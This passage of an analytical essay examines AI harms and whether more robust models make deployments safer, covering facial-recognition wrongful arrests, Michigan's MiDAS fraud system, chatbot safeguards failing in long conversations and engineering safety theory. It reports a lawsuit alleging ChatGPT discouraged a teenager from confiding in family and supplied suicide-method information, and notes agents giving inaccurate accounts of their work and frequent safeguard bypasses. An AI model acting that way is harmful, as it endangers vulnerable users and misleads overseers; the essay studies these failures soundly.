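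In a real search, some people in the database are more likely than others to be falsely matched. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the number of people from the same demographic group as the person being searched for matters most, since adding photographs of men hardly affects a search for a woman. The software may also be less accurate for some groups. British police use a system that searches more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at certain settings it produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

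Some facial recognition searches list the most similar faces even when the best match is poor. Before Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020, an examiner considered a list of 243 candidates and picked the ninth.

### What a poor image changes

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces, degraded them in five ways and searched for each in a database of 167 faces, with a fixed threshold for what counted as a match. False matches were generally most common near the original quality and became rarer as the images got worse, probably because a badly blurred face closely resembles nobody. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could cause many false matches. Misses rose with blur and low resolution, and the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest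 false-match rate.

A poor image can still make a candidate more likely to be innocent, because the software is less likely to find the thief. In the example above, suppose blur reduces h from 0.99 to 0.20 without changing the false-match rate. The share of candidates who are guilty falls from 4.7 to 1 percent. If the image is also washed out and the false-match rate rises tenfold, the search returns about 100 innocent people and the share falls to 0.1 percent. In practice, blur might also reduce the number of innocent candidates. But an investigator who gets no candidates may lower the threshold or take the top of a ranked list, and then a lookalike takes the thief's place.

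The experiment used a database of only 167 artificial faces, so it shows the direction of these effects better than their size. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) describe a possible way to detect the problem in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, using the fact that many people have several photographs in a police database. If the top candidate is the person in the picture, that person's other photographs should rank high too. Their classifier uses those ranks to predict whether the person sought is in the database, and they report that the approach is viable even for blurred pictures and faces behind sunglasses.

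Facial recognition software identified Robert Dillon as a suspect from a poor image. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes Dillon's lawsuit, which alleges that the responding officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen instead of copying it, and that the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away. The police report stated that the software had identified Dillon with 93 percent confidence. He lived some 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town.

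If the 93 percent was a similarity score, it measured how alike the software found two faces, not the probability that they belonged to the same man. That probability also depends on the size of the database and on whether the culprit was in it. An officer who reads the score as a probability might see little need for a further check.

### From a candidate to an arrest

The harm from a false match depends mostly on what the police do next. Suppose they run 1,000 searches, and in 500 of them the culprit isn't in the database. If they arrest the top candidate every time, they arrest at least 500 innocent people. Suppose instead that they also require independent evidence, such as phone records that place the candidate at the scene. If such evidence would implicate 1 innocent person in 1,000 by chance, they should expect one wrongful arrest in every 2,000 searches because the culprit wasn't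 in the database.

Dillon's lawsuit lists evidence that the police could have checked. The suspect was collecting food ordered ahead, which suggests an account with a name and a payment card. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer. The investigating officer did search licence-plate camera records, which showed no detections of Dillon's vehicles in the town around that time. Police arrested Dillon anyway in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

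According to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, the police reply that they showed two witnesses Dillon's photograph among similar ones, and both picked him. This is weaker corroboration than it seems, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man the witnesses saw, and that resemblance could have misled them too.

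In an experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants memorised a man's face from photographs, then looked at line-ups of six faces. Five were fillers, people the police would know to be innocent. The sixth was either the man himself or the person who looked most like him in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The larger the database, the more likely participants were to pick the wrong man, and the more confident they were about it. The fillers always came from lower down the similarity ranking, so a police force that chose closer fillers might see a weaker effect. But police databases hold millions of faces, so their best lookalikes will be closer than any in the experiment.

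Information about a match can also lose its warnings as people pass it on. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the thief's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran the search. The bank investigator told police in one county that Williams had been identified "using facial recognition software", without saying who had searched or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation, so an uncertain search result read like an identification by a person.

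Police officers don't always follow written rules against treating a face recognition match as evidence of identity. Police in Florence, Kentucky, have a rule that matches are only leads, according to the complaint of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026 and held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". In Britain, a match doesn't count as evidence of identity either, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

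Indiana now forbids police from holding a line-up after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Both rules would probably have prevented several of the known arrests, even though neither makes the software more accurate.

### How many wrongful arrests

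In January 2025 the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) reported at least eight wrongful arrests, citing a Washington Post investigation. Later counts are higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, Yu and Wessler name 14 people, and Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, a report on Dillon's lawsuit, gives at least 15. The 14 don't include Osorio or Jalil Richardson, whom Argueta and colleagues mention. Together these sources name 16 people in the United States by November 2026. Most of those whose race is publicly known are Black.

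Sixteen is a minimum, because a case enters the count only if someone discovers that face recognition played a part. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* describes police departments that didn't tell the people they arrested that they had used the software. Williams learned of its use only after her arrest. A defendant who has no alibi, or who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner, may never find out that police used it.

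The count also can't be converted into a rate because most American police forces don't publish how often they search. For Detroit, Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the city's police ran 100 searches in 2023. One of them led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in custody on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, although the victim had not mentioned that the suspect was pregnant. One wrongful arrest in 100 searches is a much higher proportion than one false match in a million comparisons, though one case is far too few to establish a rate.

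British police make more than 300,000 search requests a year. By November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says Alvi Choudhury spent nine hours in custody after a wrongful arrest. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, could not establish with certainty whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Its statement on the findings, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, also calls the searches a valuable tool when police use them properly.

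Even a short detention can do lasting harm. Dillon spent one night in jail, but his mugshot is still online, and according to his complaint, strangers approach him about the case. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her lawsuit alleges that she lost her home, car and belongings while she was in jail.

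### Michigan's fraud detector

Face searches harm people one at a time, because a detective has to act on each result. By contrast, the state unemployment agency in Michigan introduced a computer system in October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and until August 2015 let it find people guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes how claimants say MiDAS worked. The system compared their claims with what employers reported. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over all the weeks in the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven. MiDAS would assign her $462 for every week, so she would appear to have hidden $3,231 of income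 while drawing benefits.

The system then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer had reason to check. If she didn't reply within ten days, it marked her as having lied. It thus used guesses in place of missing data about when she earned the money and why she didn't reply, and both guesses counted against her. If she had drawn $300 a week, the agency would demand the $2,100 back plus a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500 before interest. It could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

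The state accused roughly 40,000 people. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. When an official had played some part in a finding, the error rate was lower but still about 44 percent. Some of those accused went bankrupt. The state repaid about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

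The 93 percent is less surprising if cheating is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 claimant in 100 cheats, and that a system flags every cheat and 10 percent of honest claimants. Out of 1,000 claimants, it flags 10 cheats and 99 honest people, so 91 percent of its accusations are false, even though it treats 90 percent of honest claimants correctly. Any search for something rare has this problem.

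MiDAS applied the same mistake about quarterly pay to the whole state, making more than 30 automatic findings a day, whereas a caseworker who made that mistake would have wronged only the people on her own list until a colleague noticed. Each claimant saw a single letter and had to appeal alone, so only the agency could see the pattern that would have exposed the error. One advantage of correlated errors is that a single correction stops them all. The agency could also have given the system a safe state, in which a case stayed open when a claimant didn't answer until an official had spoken to her, though this would have meant catching some cheats later.

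### Long conversations with chatbots

AI systems can cause psychological harm directly, with no institution between the system and the user. People talk about their troubles with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and with companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner and invite such conversations. Developers train these systems to respond to talk of suicide by expressing concern and pointing the user to a crisis line.

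In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said that these safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. The company explained that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Longer conversations would make a failure more likely even if safeguards did not weaken as a conversation went on. Suppose a safeguard works on 99 percent of dangerous messages and its failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, over 10 such messages, and about 87 percent over 200. Testing on single messages would give the same 99 percent success rate for both conversations.

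Several families have sued AI companies over suicides. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the companion service Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that he had become dependent on one of Character.AI's characters. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has decided what caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

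The two accounts of Adam Raine's conversations may both be true, because a safeguard can work 100 times and then fail. The earlier successes don't make up for the failure. Establishing whether such a failure caused a death is much harder than establishing whether a car's faulty brakes did, because people who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already in danger.

Measurements support the concern, though few of them test safeguards over conversations as long as those in the lawsuits. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several. Performance fell by 39 percent on average when the tasks came in pieces, mostly because the models made assumptions early and then stuck to them. The tasks were ones such as programming, so the result shows that long conversations are a disturbance,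 but not how they affect someone in distress. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested a closer case, in which eight models responded to simulated users who became more and more delusional over 12 messages. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the replies that called for one, and did worse when the user only hinted at the danger.

Developers have since tried to fix this. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 stayed over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time, so even a small failure rate could affect many of them.

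Vulnerable users change all three factors that engineers use to rate a hazard. Severity is higher, because a remark that would annoy most people could push someone in crisis towards suicide. Exposure is higher if lonely people have longer conversations with the chatbot, because its safeguards are weakest late in a conversation. The failure is also harder to control, because the only person who could notice it is the one least able to judge it. Testing the chatbot on calm users with short questions would miss this combination.

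A link between chatbot use and loneliness is plausible, but its cause is hard to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to talk more. Too much caution can also cause harm, because a chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide may leave someone with nobody to tell.

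### When the system works as designed

In all these cases, something went wrong with the system or with how people used it. A system can also do harm by working exactly as its developers intended, and people who study AI disagree about how much of the harm happens this way.

Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about AI too readily assume that it works, and that critics should ask whether a system does what its vendor claims before they ask whether it is ethical. The paper sorts failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment (including a lack of robustness) and false claims about what a product can do. A practical advantage of this approach is that regulators can apply existing laws against defective products and false advertising without first agreeing on what fairness means.

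The opposing worry is that talk of malfunction hides the harm done by systems that work as intended. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. In his view, this was not a technical failure, because the system had learned accurately from biased past decisions. Similarly, he argues that social media recommendation systems do what their developers want when they hold people's attention, even if they spread misinformation. If critics object only to errors, a company can fix those errors and keep running a system that causes harm.

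One way to test the boundary is to imagine that the system makes no errors at its assigned task, and ask what harm remains.

| System | Harm that would remain without errors |
|---|---|
| Face search for a suspect | Little, though a correct name doesn't prove guilt |
| MiDAS | Heavy penalties for people who did cheat |
| Hiring system that imitates past decisions | All of the discrimination |
| Recommendations that maximise attention | Most of it, and perhaps more |
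| Face search to identify peaceful protesters | More, because nobody escapes identification |

Raji and colleagues are therefore right about most of the wrongful arrests and most of what MiDAS did, and Terren is right about the last three rows. Whether the hiring system fails depends on how its task is described. It works if the task is to predict whom past managers would have chosen, but if the task is to find the best candidates, it fails whenever it marks down a good one because of her college. An employer legally barred from discriminating needs a system that finds the best candidates, so the discrimination is a failure under the definition used here. But it isn't a robustness failure, and making the system more stable under noise or odd formatting would only make it discriminate more consistently.

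Some harms occur even though the software has not malfunctioned and nobody set out to discriminate. In 2024, tests showed that the British police's face search produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned any potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Some of the lost matches were correct. Police forces complained, and the chiefs soon lowered the threshold again. The police chose more leads over fewer false matches, and the people most likely to be falsely matched had no say in the choice. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) defends the arrangement on the ground that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every match.

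## Whether a more robust model makes a deployment safer

After an AI system has hurt someone, a natural response is to demand a more robust model. People rarely spell out the reasoning, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A more robust model fails less often under disturbance.
2. A model that fails less often has fewer dangerous failures, the ones that create a hazard where they occur.
3. Fewer dangerous failures lead to less harm.
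4. The use stays the same.
5. Therefore the deployment is safer.

The argument fits the crash in Tempe. If Uber's software had kept a stable label for the woman, it might have predicted her path in time to stop the car. But any of the four premises can be false, and a developer who tests only the model is unlikely to notice when the third or fourth is false.

### Robust against the wrong thing

In practice, the first premise holds for the disturbances that the developer prepared for, but a model can improve on those while getting worse on others.

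In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with one kind of distortion. The classifiers beat people on that distortion but did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make them robust to noise that slightly shifts the brightness of every pixel, though both look like static to a person. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that training against random noise often makes a model worse at handling changes in contrast. A car with such a model might handle grainy images at night better but do worse in fog, which lowers contrast.

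Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate in ordinary conditions. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) prove this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model must distinguish two kinds of sign, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. It has one strong clue that equals y 95 percent of the time and −y otherwise. It also has 10,000 weak clues, each an independent random number with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. A single weak clue is nearly worthless, but the average of them all has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. That average falls on the wrong side of zero only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, which happens 0.13 percent of the time.

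If an attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a model that relies on the average will almost always be wrong. The change in any one weak clue would be too small to notice. The strong clue is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign.

| | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model that averages the weak clues | 0.13% | 99.87% |
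| Model that uses the strong clue | 5% | 5% |

The second model is far more robust, but it makes almost 40 times as many errors as the first in ordinary conditions. It fails less often overall only if attackers tamper with more than about 1 input in 20. A bank that screens payments for fraud might face that many attacks, but a fruit-sorting camera will not.

The conflict in this example may not be inherent in real data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that in common image collections, pictures of different things differ enough that a model could in principle be both accurate and robust. The training methods they examined did not achieve both. A defender of the first premise can therefore say that the conflict is a limit of current methods, but a hospital or a car maker can only buy models that already exist. The premise needs to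 specify which disturbances it covers and include failures in ordinary conditions too.

### Which failures go away

Suppose a car's detector makes 1,000 errors in a month of driving, of which 10 are dangerous, and retraining halves the total. If retraining halves every kind of error, 5 dangerous ones remain. If it removes only benign errors, such as missed cars 200 metres away, all 10 dangerous ones remain. If it removes 502 benign errors but adds 2 dangerous ones, there are now 12 dangerous ones. The developer would report the same 50 percent improvement in all three cases.

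The number of dangerous failures is the total number of failures multiplied by the share that are dangerous. If a more robust model has half as many failures but the dangerous share doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the number of dangerous failures stays the same.

There is some reason to expect s to rise. A developer who wants a better average will work on common errors, because they offer the largest gain and the training data contain many examples of them. The textbook chapter *Safety* notes that rare situations, such as sinkholes or art made of traffic lights, hardly affect a model's overall accuracy, so a developer could ignore them and score almost as well. It recommends separate test sets for them.

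However, dangerous and benign failures often have the same cause. A detector that misses cars in heavy spray misses them at both 200 metres and 10 metres, and a developer who fixes the spray problem removes both kinds of error. The second premise is therefore fairly safe to assume when the developer has fixed a known cause of dangerous failures, but not when the only evidence is a higher average score.

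### The gas tank

The third premise is that harm falls along with the number of dangerous failures. Nancy Leveson gives a counterexample in *Engineering a Safer World*. If engineers make a pressure tank stronger, it will burst less often. But when it does burst, the pressure inside will be higher, and the explosion may do more damage.

Expected harm is the number of bursts multiplied by the average harm from each. The energy in the compressed gas grows roughly in proportion to its pressure, so a tank that bursts at 40 bar releases about twice as much as one that bursts at 20. If harm grows in proportion to energy, the stronger tank is safer only if it bursts less than half as often. It may well do so, but counting bursts isn't enough to show which tank is safer.

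*Safety* retells the example and adds a relief valve, which lets gas out when the pressure gets too high. A thin-walled tank that would burst at 20 bar but has a valve that opens at 10 bar can be safer than a thick-walled tank without a valve.

A valve has to release the gas somewhere, which is a problem if the gas is flammable or toxic. It can also fail. One tank of compressed air burst because somebody had installed its protective disc, which should have given way first, upside down. If the valve fails, the strength of the walls matters again, so a cautious engineer would want both a valve and strong walls. Engineers have to choose between them only because money and time are limited, and *Safety* warns that developers who concentrate on making a model more reliable may overlook cheaper safeguards around it.

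When an AI model becomes more robust, the harm per failure can rise because the remaining failures are harder to spot. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 98 percent of obvious dose errors but only 18 percent of plausible ones. If a more robust speech recogniser makes fewer errors but a larger share of them are plausible, she will miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

| Per million notes | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Errors she misses |
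|---|---|---|---|
| Old recogniser | 90 | 10 | 10.0 |
| New recogniser, fewer obvious errors | 10 | 10 | 8.4 |
| New recogniser, some obvious errors now plausible | 5 | 15 | 12.4 |

Both new recognisers make 80 percent fewer errors than the old one, but the number of errors the nurse misses falls by only 16 percent with the first and rises by 24 percent with the second. This rise could happen if the second recogniser uses a language model to predict muffled words. Where the old one might have written "ate tea units", which would make any nurse stop, the new one writes a wrong dose that looks normal because doctors often prescribe it.

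A safety check for dictation software might hold any insulin order that is more than twice the patient's last dose until the doctor confirms it. If the last dose was eight units, the check would hold an order for eighty, however error-prone the speech recogniser is, but it would let a mistaken order for ten through.

### Safe systems with poor models

A system with a poor model can still be safe if its safeguards limit what the model can do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, gives the example of an app that labels a photograph either "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Whether the model was hopeless or more intelligent than any person would make no difference to safety, because the app lets it give only those two answers.

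Limiting a system's outputs makes it safe only if nothing serious depends on which one it gives. The hot dog classifier meets that condition, but the example is easy to misapply to systems that don't. A face search that answers "match" or "no match" has just as few outputs, and a false match can put an innocent person in jail for months.

For more serious uses, *Safety* suggests checking robustness while the system is running. Before the system acts on an output, it checks whether slightly altered versions of the input would have produced the same output. If a blurred copy of a stop sign image gets a different label from the original, the system relies on neither label and turns to a backup or a person. This check doesn't make the model more robust, but it triggers a safeguard when the model's output is fragile.

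Thorough checks of this kind often take as much computation as several thousand runs of the model. That could be acceptable for a note that a nurse will read in an hour, but a car that processes ten frames a second would need tens of thousands of runs every second. These checks also miss errors that stay the same from run to run, such as ChatGPT Health's advice on the asthma attack.

### Accidents in which every part worked

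The opposite case is an accident in which no component fell short of its specification. *Engineering a Safer World* describes two.

The Mars Polar Lander was a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When it unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as expected. The software's engineers had been told to assume that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software switched off the descent engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications.

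The other accident happened at a chemical plant in Britain, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into a reactor. Its programmers had been told to make it leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, when it had just added the catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate, as specified, and the reactor overheated. The relief valve opened and released the reactor's contents into the air.

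Keeping an output steady despite a disturbance is close to the formal definition of robustness. This is usually a sensible response to a low-oil warning, but here it caused the accident.

Both systems could be called fragile. The lander could not cope with a false signal, and under the broad definition of failure used here, software that switches off the engines in mid-air has failed. Leveson measures failure against a component's specified requirements, so some of the disagreement is about what "failure" means. But the broad definition would not have helped anyone who tested the lander's software by itself, because finding the problem required knowing what the legs would do to the sensors.

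Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an engineer with more than 30 years in the reliability field accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe, but maintains that reliability and safety tend to go together. Both can be right, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. Leveson's examples show that a more reliable component doesn't always make a system safer, but they don't show how often it does.

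### When the use changes

The fourth premise is about people rather than models. If a system gets better, its owners may use it more, watch it less and send it into harder conditions. We can write the harm as a product:

harm = uses × dangerous failures per use × share that nobody catches × harm per uncaught failure.

Suppose a more robust model halves the second factor, the failure rate per use. If the owner then uses it 50 percent more, and the share of failures that nobody catches rises from 10 to 15 percent, the harm is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125, an increase of 12.5 percent despite the lower failure rate.

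Sometimes a system's use expands without anyone deciding that it should. A robotaxi might pull over when its detector's confidence drops in fog. With a more robust detector, confidence stays high in thicker fog. The detector makes fewer errors in any given fog, but the car now drives through fog in which it would previously have parked. Leveson describes a similar conflict between moving to a safe state and continuing the task at greater risk.

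Antilock brakes, for example, make braking more robust to rain and ice by stopping the wheels from locking on slippery roads. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo observed Norwegian taxis and found that those with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), Kahane and Dang estimated that cars with antilock brakes in the United States had 6 percent fewer crashes overall but about as many fatal ones. These cars had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians but more fatal run-off-road crashes.

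Overconfidence may not have been to blame for the cars that ran off the road, and the taxi drivers who followed closely might have done so with any brakes. Drivers also don't always offset a gain in safety by driving less carefully. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes of passenger cars by about a third, according to Dang's *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2007). This may be because most drivers never notice it working and so don't change how they drive.

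Organisations adapt as well. Air traffic control has to keep aircraft apart and get as many as possible through the same airspace. Leveson points out that letting aircraft fly closer together is one way to fit more in. Better radar could therefore lead to more flights instead of wider safety margins.

Past success can also make safety work look unnecessary. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes the launch of a military satellite on a Titan rocket in 1999. The programme office had reduced its safety work because it thought this was no longer needed, or that other tasks needed the resources more. Its risk analysis covered only problems from earlier launches. The process for producing the numbers used by the software had never caused trouble, so the office rated it as low risk. That process was one of the critical factors in the loss of the satellite, which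 was left in a useless orbit. The satellite and the rocket had cost more than $1.2 billion.

Such a case is persuasive but one-sided, because accident reports leave out the programmes that cut their safety work and had no accident. The evidence for AI is even thinner. Uber dropped the second operator from its test cars before the crash in Tempe, and radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's findings in the second year than at first, but neither example measures what people do when a model becomes more robust. A good study would give similar teams a more robust or a less robust version of the same system, then track how closely they check it and what they use it for.

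The problem may nonetheless grow. Qi and colleagues observe that people increasingly supervise AI agents only from time to time. They also warn that an agent's inaccurate explanations of what it did may lead people to trust it too much. As agents get better at long tasks, their owners have less reason to interrupt them, and an error can go further before anyone checks.

Wider use of a system can reduce total harm if the system replaces something more dangerous. Suppose a city has 3 million taxi trips a year. A robotaxi service handles 1 million of them and causes 4 injuries per million trips, while human drivers handle the rest and cause 10 per million. A more robust model then cuts the robotaxi rate to 2, and the service takes over the other 2 million trips. Robotaxi injuries rise from 4 to 6 a year, but the city's total falls from 24 to 6. Whether wider use cancels the benefit of a better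 model therefore depends on what people would otherwise have used.

### Where safety lies

If so much depends on safeguards and people, one might conclude that safety isn't a property of models at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue for nearly this in *AI safety is not a model property*, though they allow a few exceptions and mainly discuss misuse.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may be harmless, such as a note about an urgent deadline that asks the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which is not given to the model that writes the email.

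Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for such an email in the same words, and one of them is a criminal. The model sees only the words, so it has to treat all 1,000 alike, either helping the criminal or turning away 999 honest people. More robustness wouldn't help, because the model hasn't misread anything. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences where the attack reaches its target, such as software that scans incoming email and lists of known malicious sites.

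For misuse of this kind, the argument seems to me unanswerable as long as the request reveals nothing about the purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument is weaker for accidents. A hospital has good reason to give the model context that a criminal would hide. A speech recogniser with access to the patient's chart could flag a dose of eighty units for someone who has always had eight. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that studying models makes sense when people might rely on flawed medical or legal advice, and that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used.

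In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that it sometimes makes sense to put a safety measure in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings. He thinks that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either don't help.

Whisper's invented sentences are a strong example in support of this position. OpenAI can reduce the problem once, at the source, for every clinic that uses a product built on Whisper. Each clinic could add its own check for text that nobody spoke, but many don't know about the weakness, and a small practice has no engineers. The same goes for any disturbance that is common almost everywhere, such as silence in speech or typing errors in text.

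The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Keefe's claim is about where to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly about what safety depends on. Better tyres are a sensible way to make driving safer, even though nobody can judge how safe a tyre is without knowing the car and the road. Some of the dispute is probably also about what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic count as AI safety.

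Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were. A company could establish that a model was safe before releasing it, and would be liable only if that guarantee failed. A hospital might similarly take a high robustness score as permission to skip its own assessment.

McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of assessment instead of choosing between them. Developers of general models would describe the ways in which their models tend to go wrong, and engineers who know a particular use would work out what each of these could do there. For the second step, they suggest adapting a method from the chemical industry that uses prompt words such as "omission" and "too much". Applied to dictated insulin orders, it might begin like this:

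| Prompt word | What the recogniser might do | What the hospital has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave out the dose | Will the nurse ask, or assume the usual dose? |
| Commission | Invent an order during a pause | Does anyone compare the note with the recording? |
| Too much | Write "eighty" for "eight" | Does anything stop an unusually large dose? |
| Other than | Write the name of another drug | Does the pharmacist know the diagnosis? |

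The hospital's answers to the questions in the last column determine which kind of robustness is worth pursuing. If nurses always ask about a missing dose, a recogniser that leaves a gap when it is unsure is safer than one that guesses, even if the guess is usually right.

McDermid and colleagues also explain why a single robustness figure for a model can't show whether a deployment is safe. Traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to get around a language model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. They point out that whether this is too often depends on the use. Suppose attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. If one conversation in a million contains a single attempt, one in 5 million contains a successful one. But an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of succeeding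 at least once.

Their proposal is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to deploy a system, but also the least finished. They say the link between the two assessments still needs research. Engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, and McDermid and colleagues think this is impossible at the scale on which people use general models. A safeguard built on the same underlying model may share its weaknesses.

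### What is left of the argument

Only a weaker version of the original argument holds. A more robust model makes a deployment safer when it removes dangerous failures, the remaining failures don't become much worse or harder to catch, and its use doesn't expand enough to cancel the gain.

This version is easiest to satisfy where nobody can step in, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian at 70 km/h. There is little human vigilance for a better model to erode, so almost every dangerous miss the developer prevents is a real gain. Where the system can wait, simply having it pause may prevent more harm than a better model would, and cost less.

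The owner of a system also has some control over whether the conditions hold. Suppose a hospital installs a recogniser that makes half as many dose errors. If it keeps the pharmacist's check and the remaining errors are no harder to spot, half as many wrong doses will reach patients. If it removes the check to pay for the recogniser, and staff used to miss 1 wrong dose in 10, five times as many wrong doses will reach patients as before, because all the remaining errors now get through.

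## How much robustness is enough, and how it is shown

No developer can remove every dangerous failure, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable, and people can reasonably disagree about that number. Finding out whether a system stays below it requires evidence, and the rarer the failure, the more evidence is needed.

### Four standards

Regulators of older technologies have faced this question for decades. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, collect several of their principles, which researchers now borrow for AI. Most proposals come down to one of these standards:

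- *A fixed tolerable rate.* The system may cause at most a certain number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or use. One way to set the number is to start from the natural death rate of the people least likely to die, and allow a new technology to add no significant risk to it.
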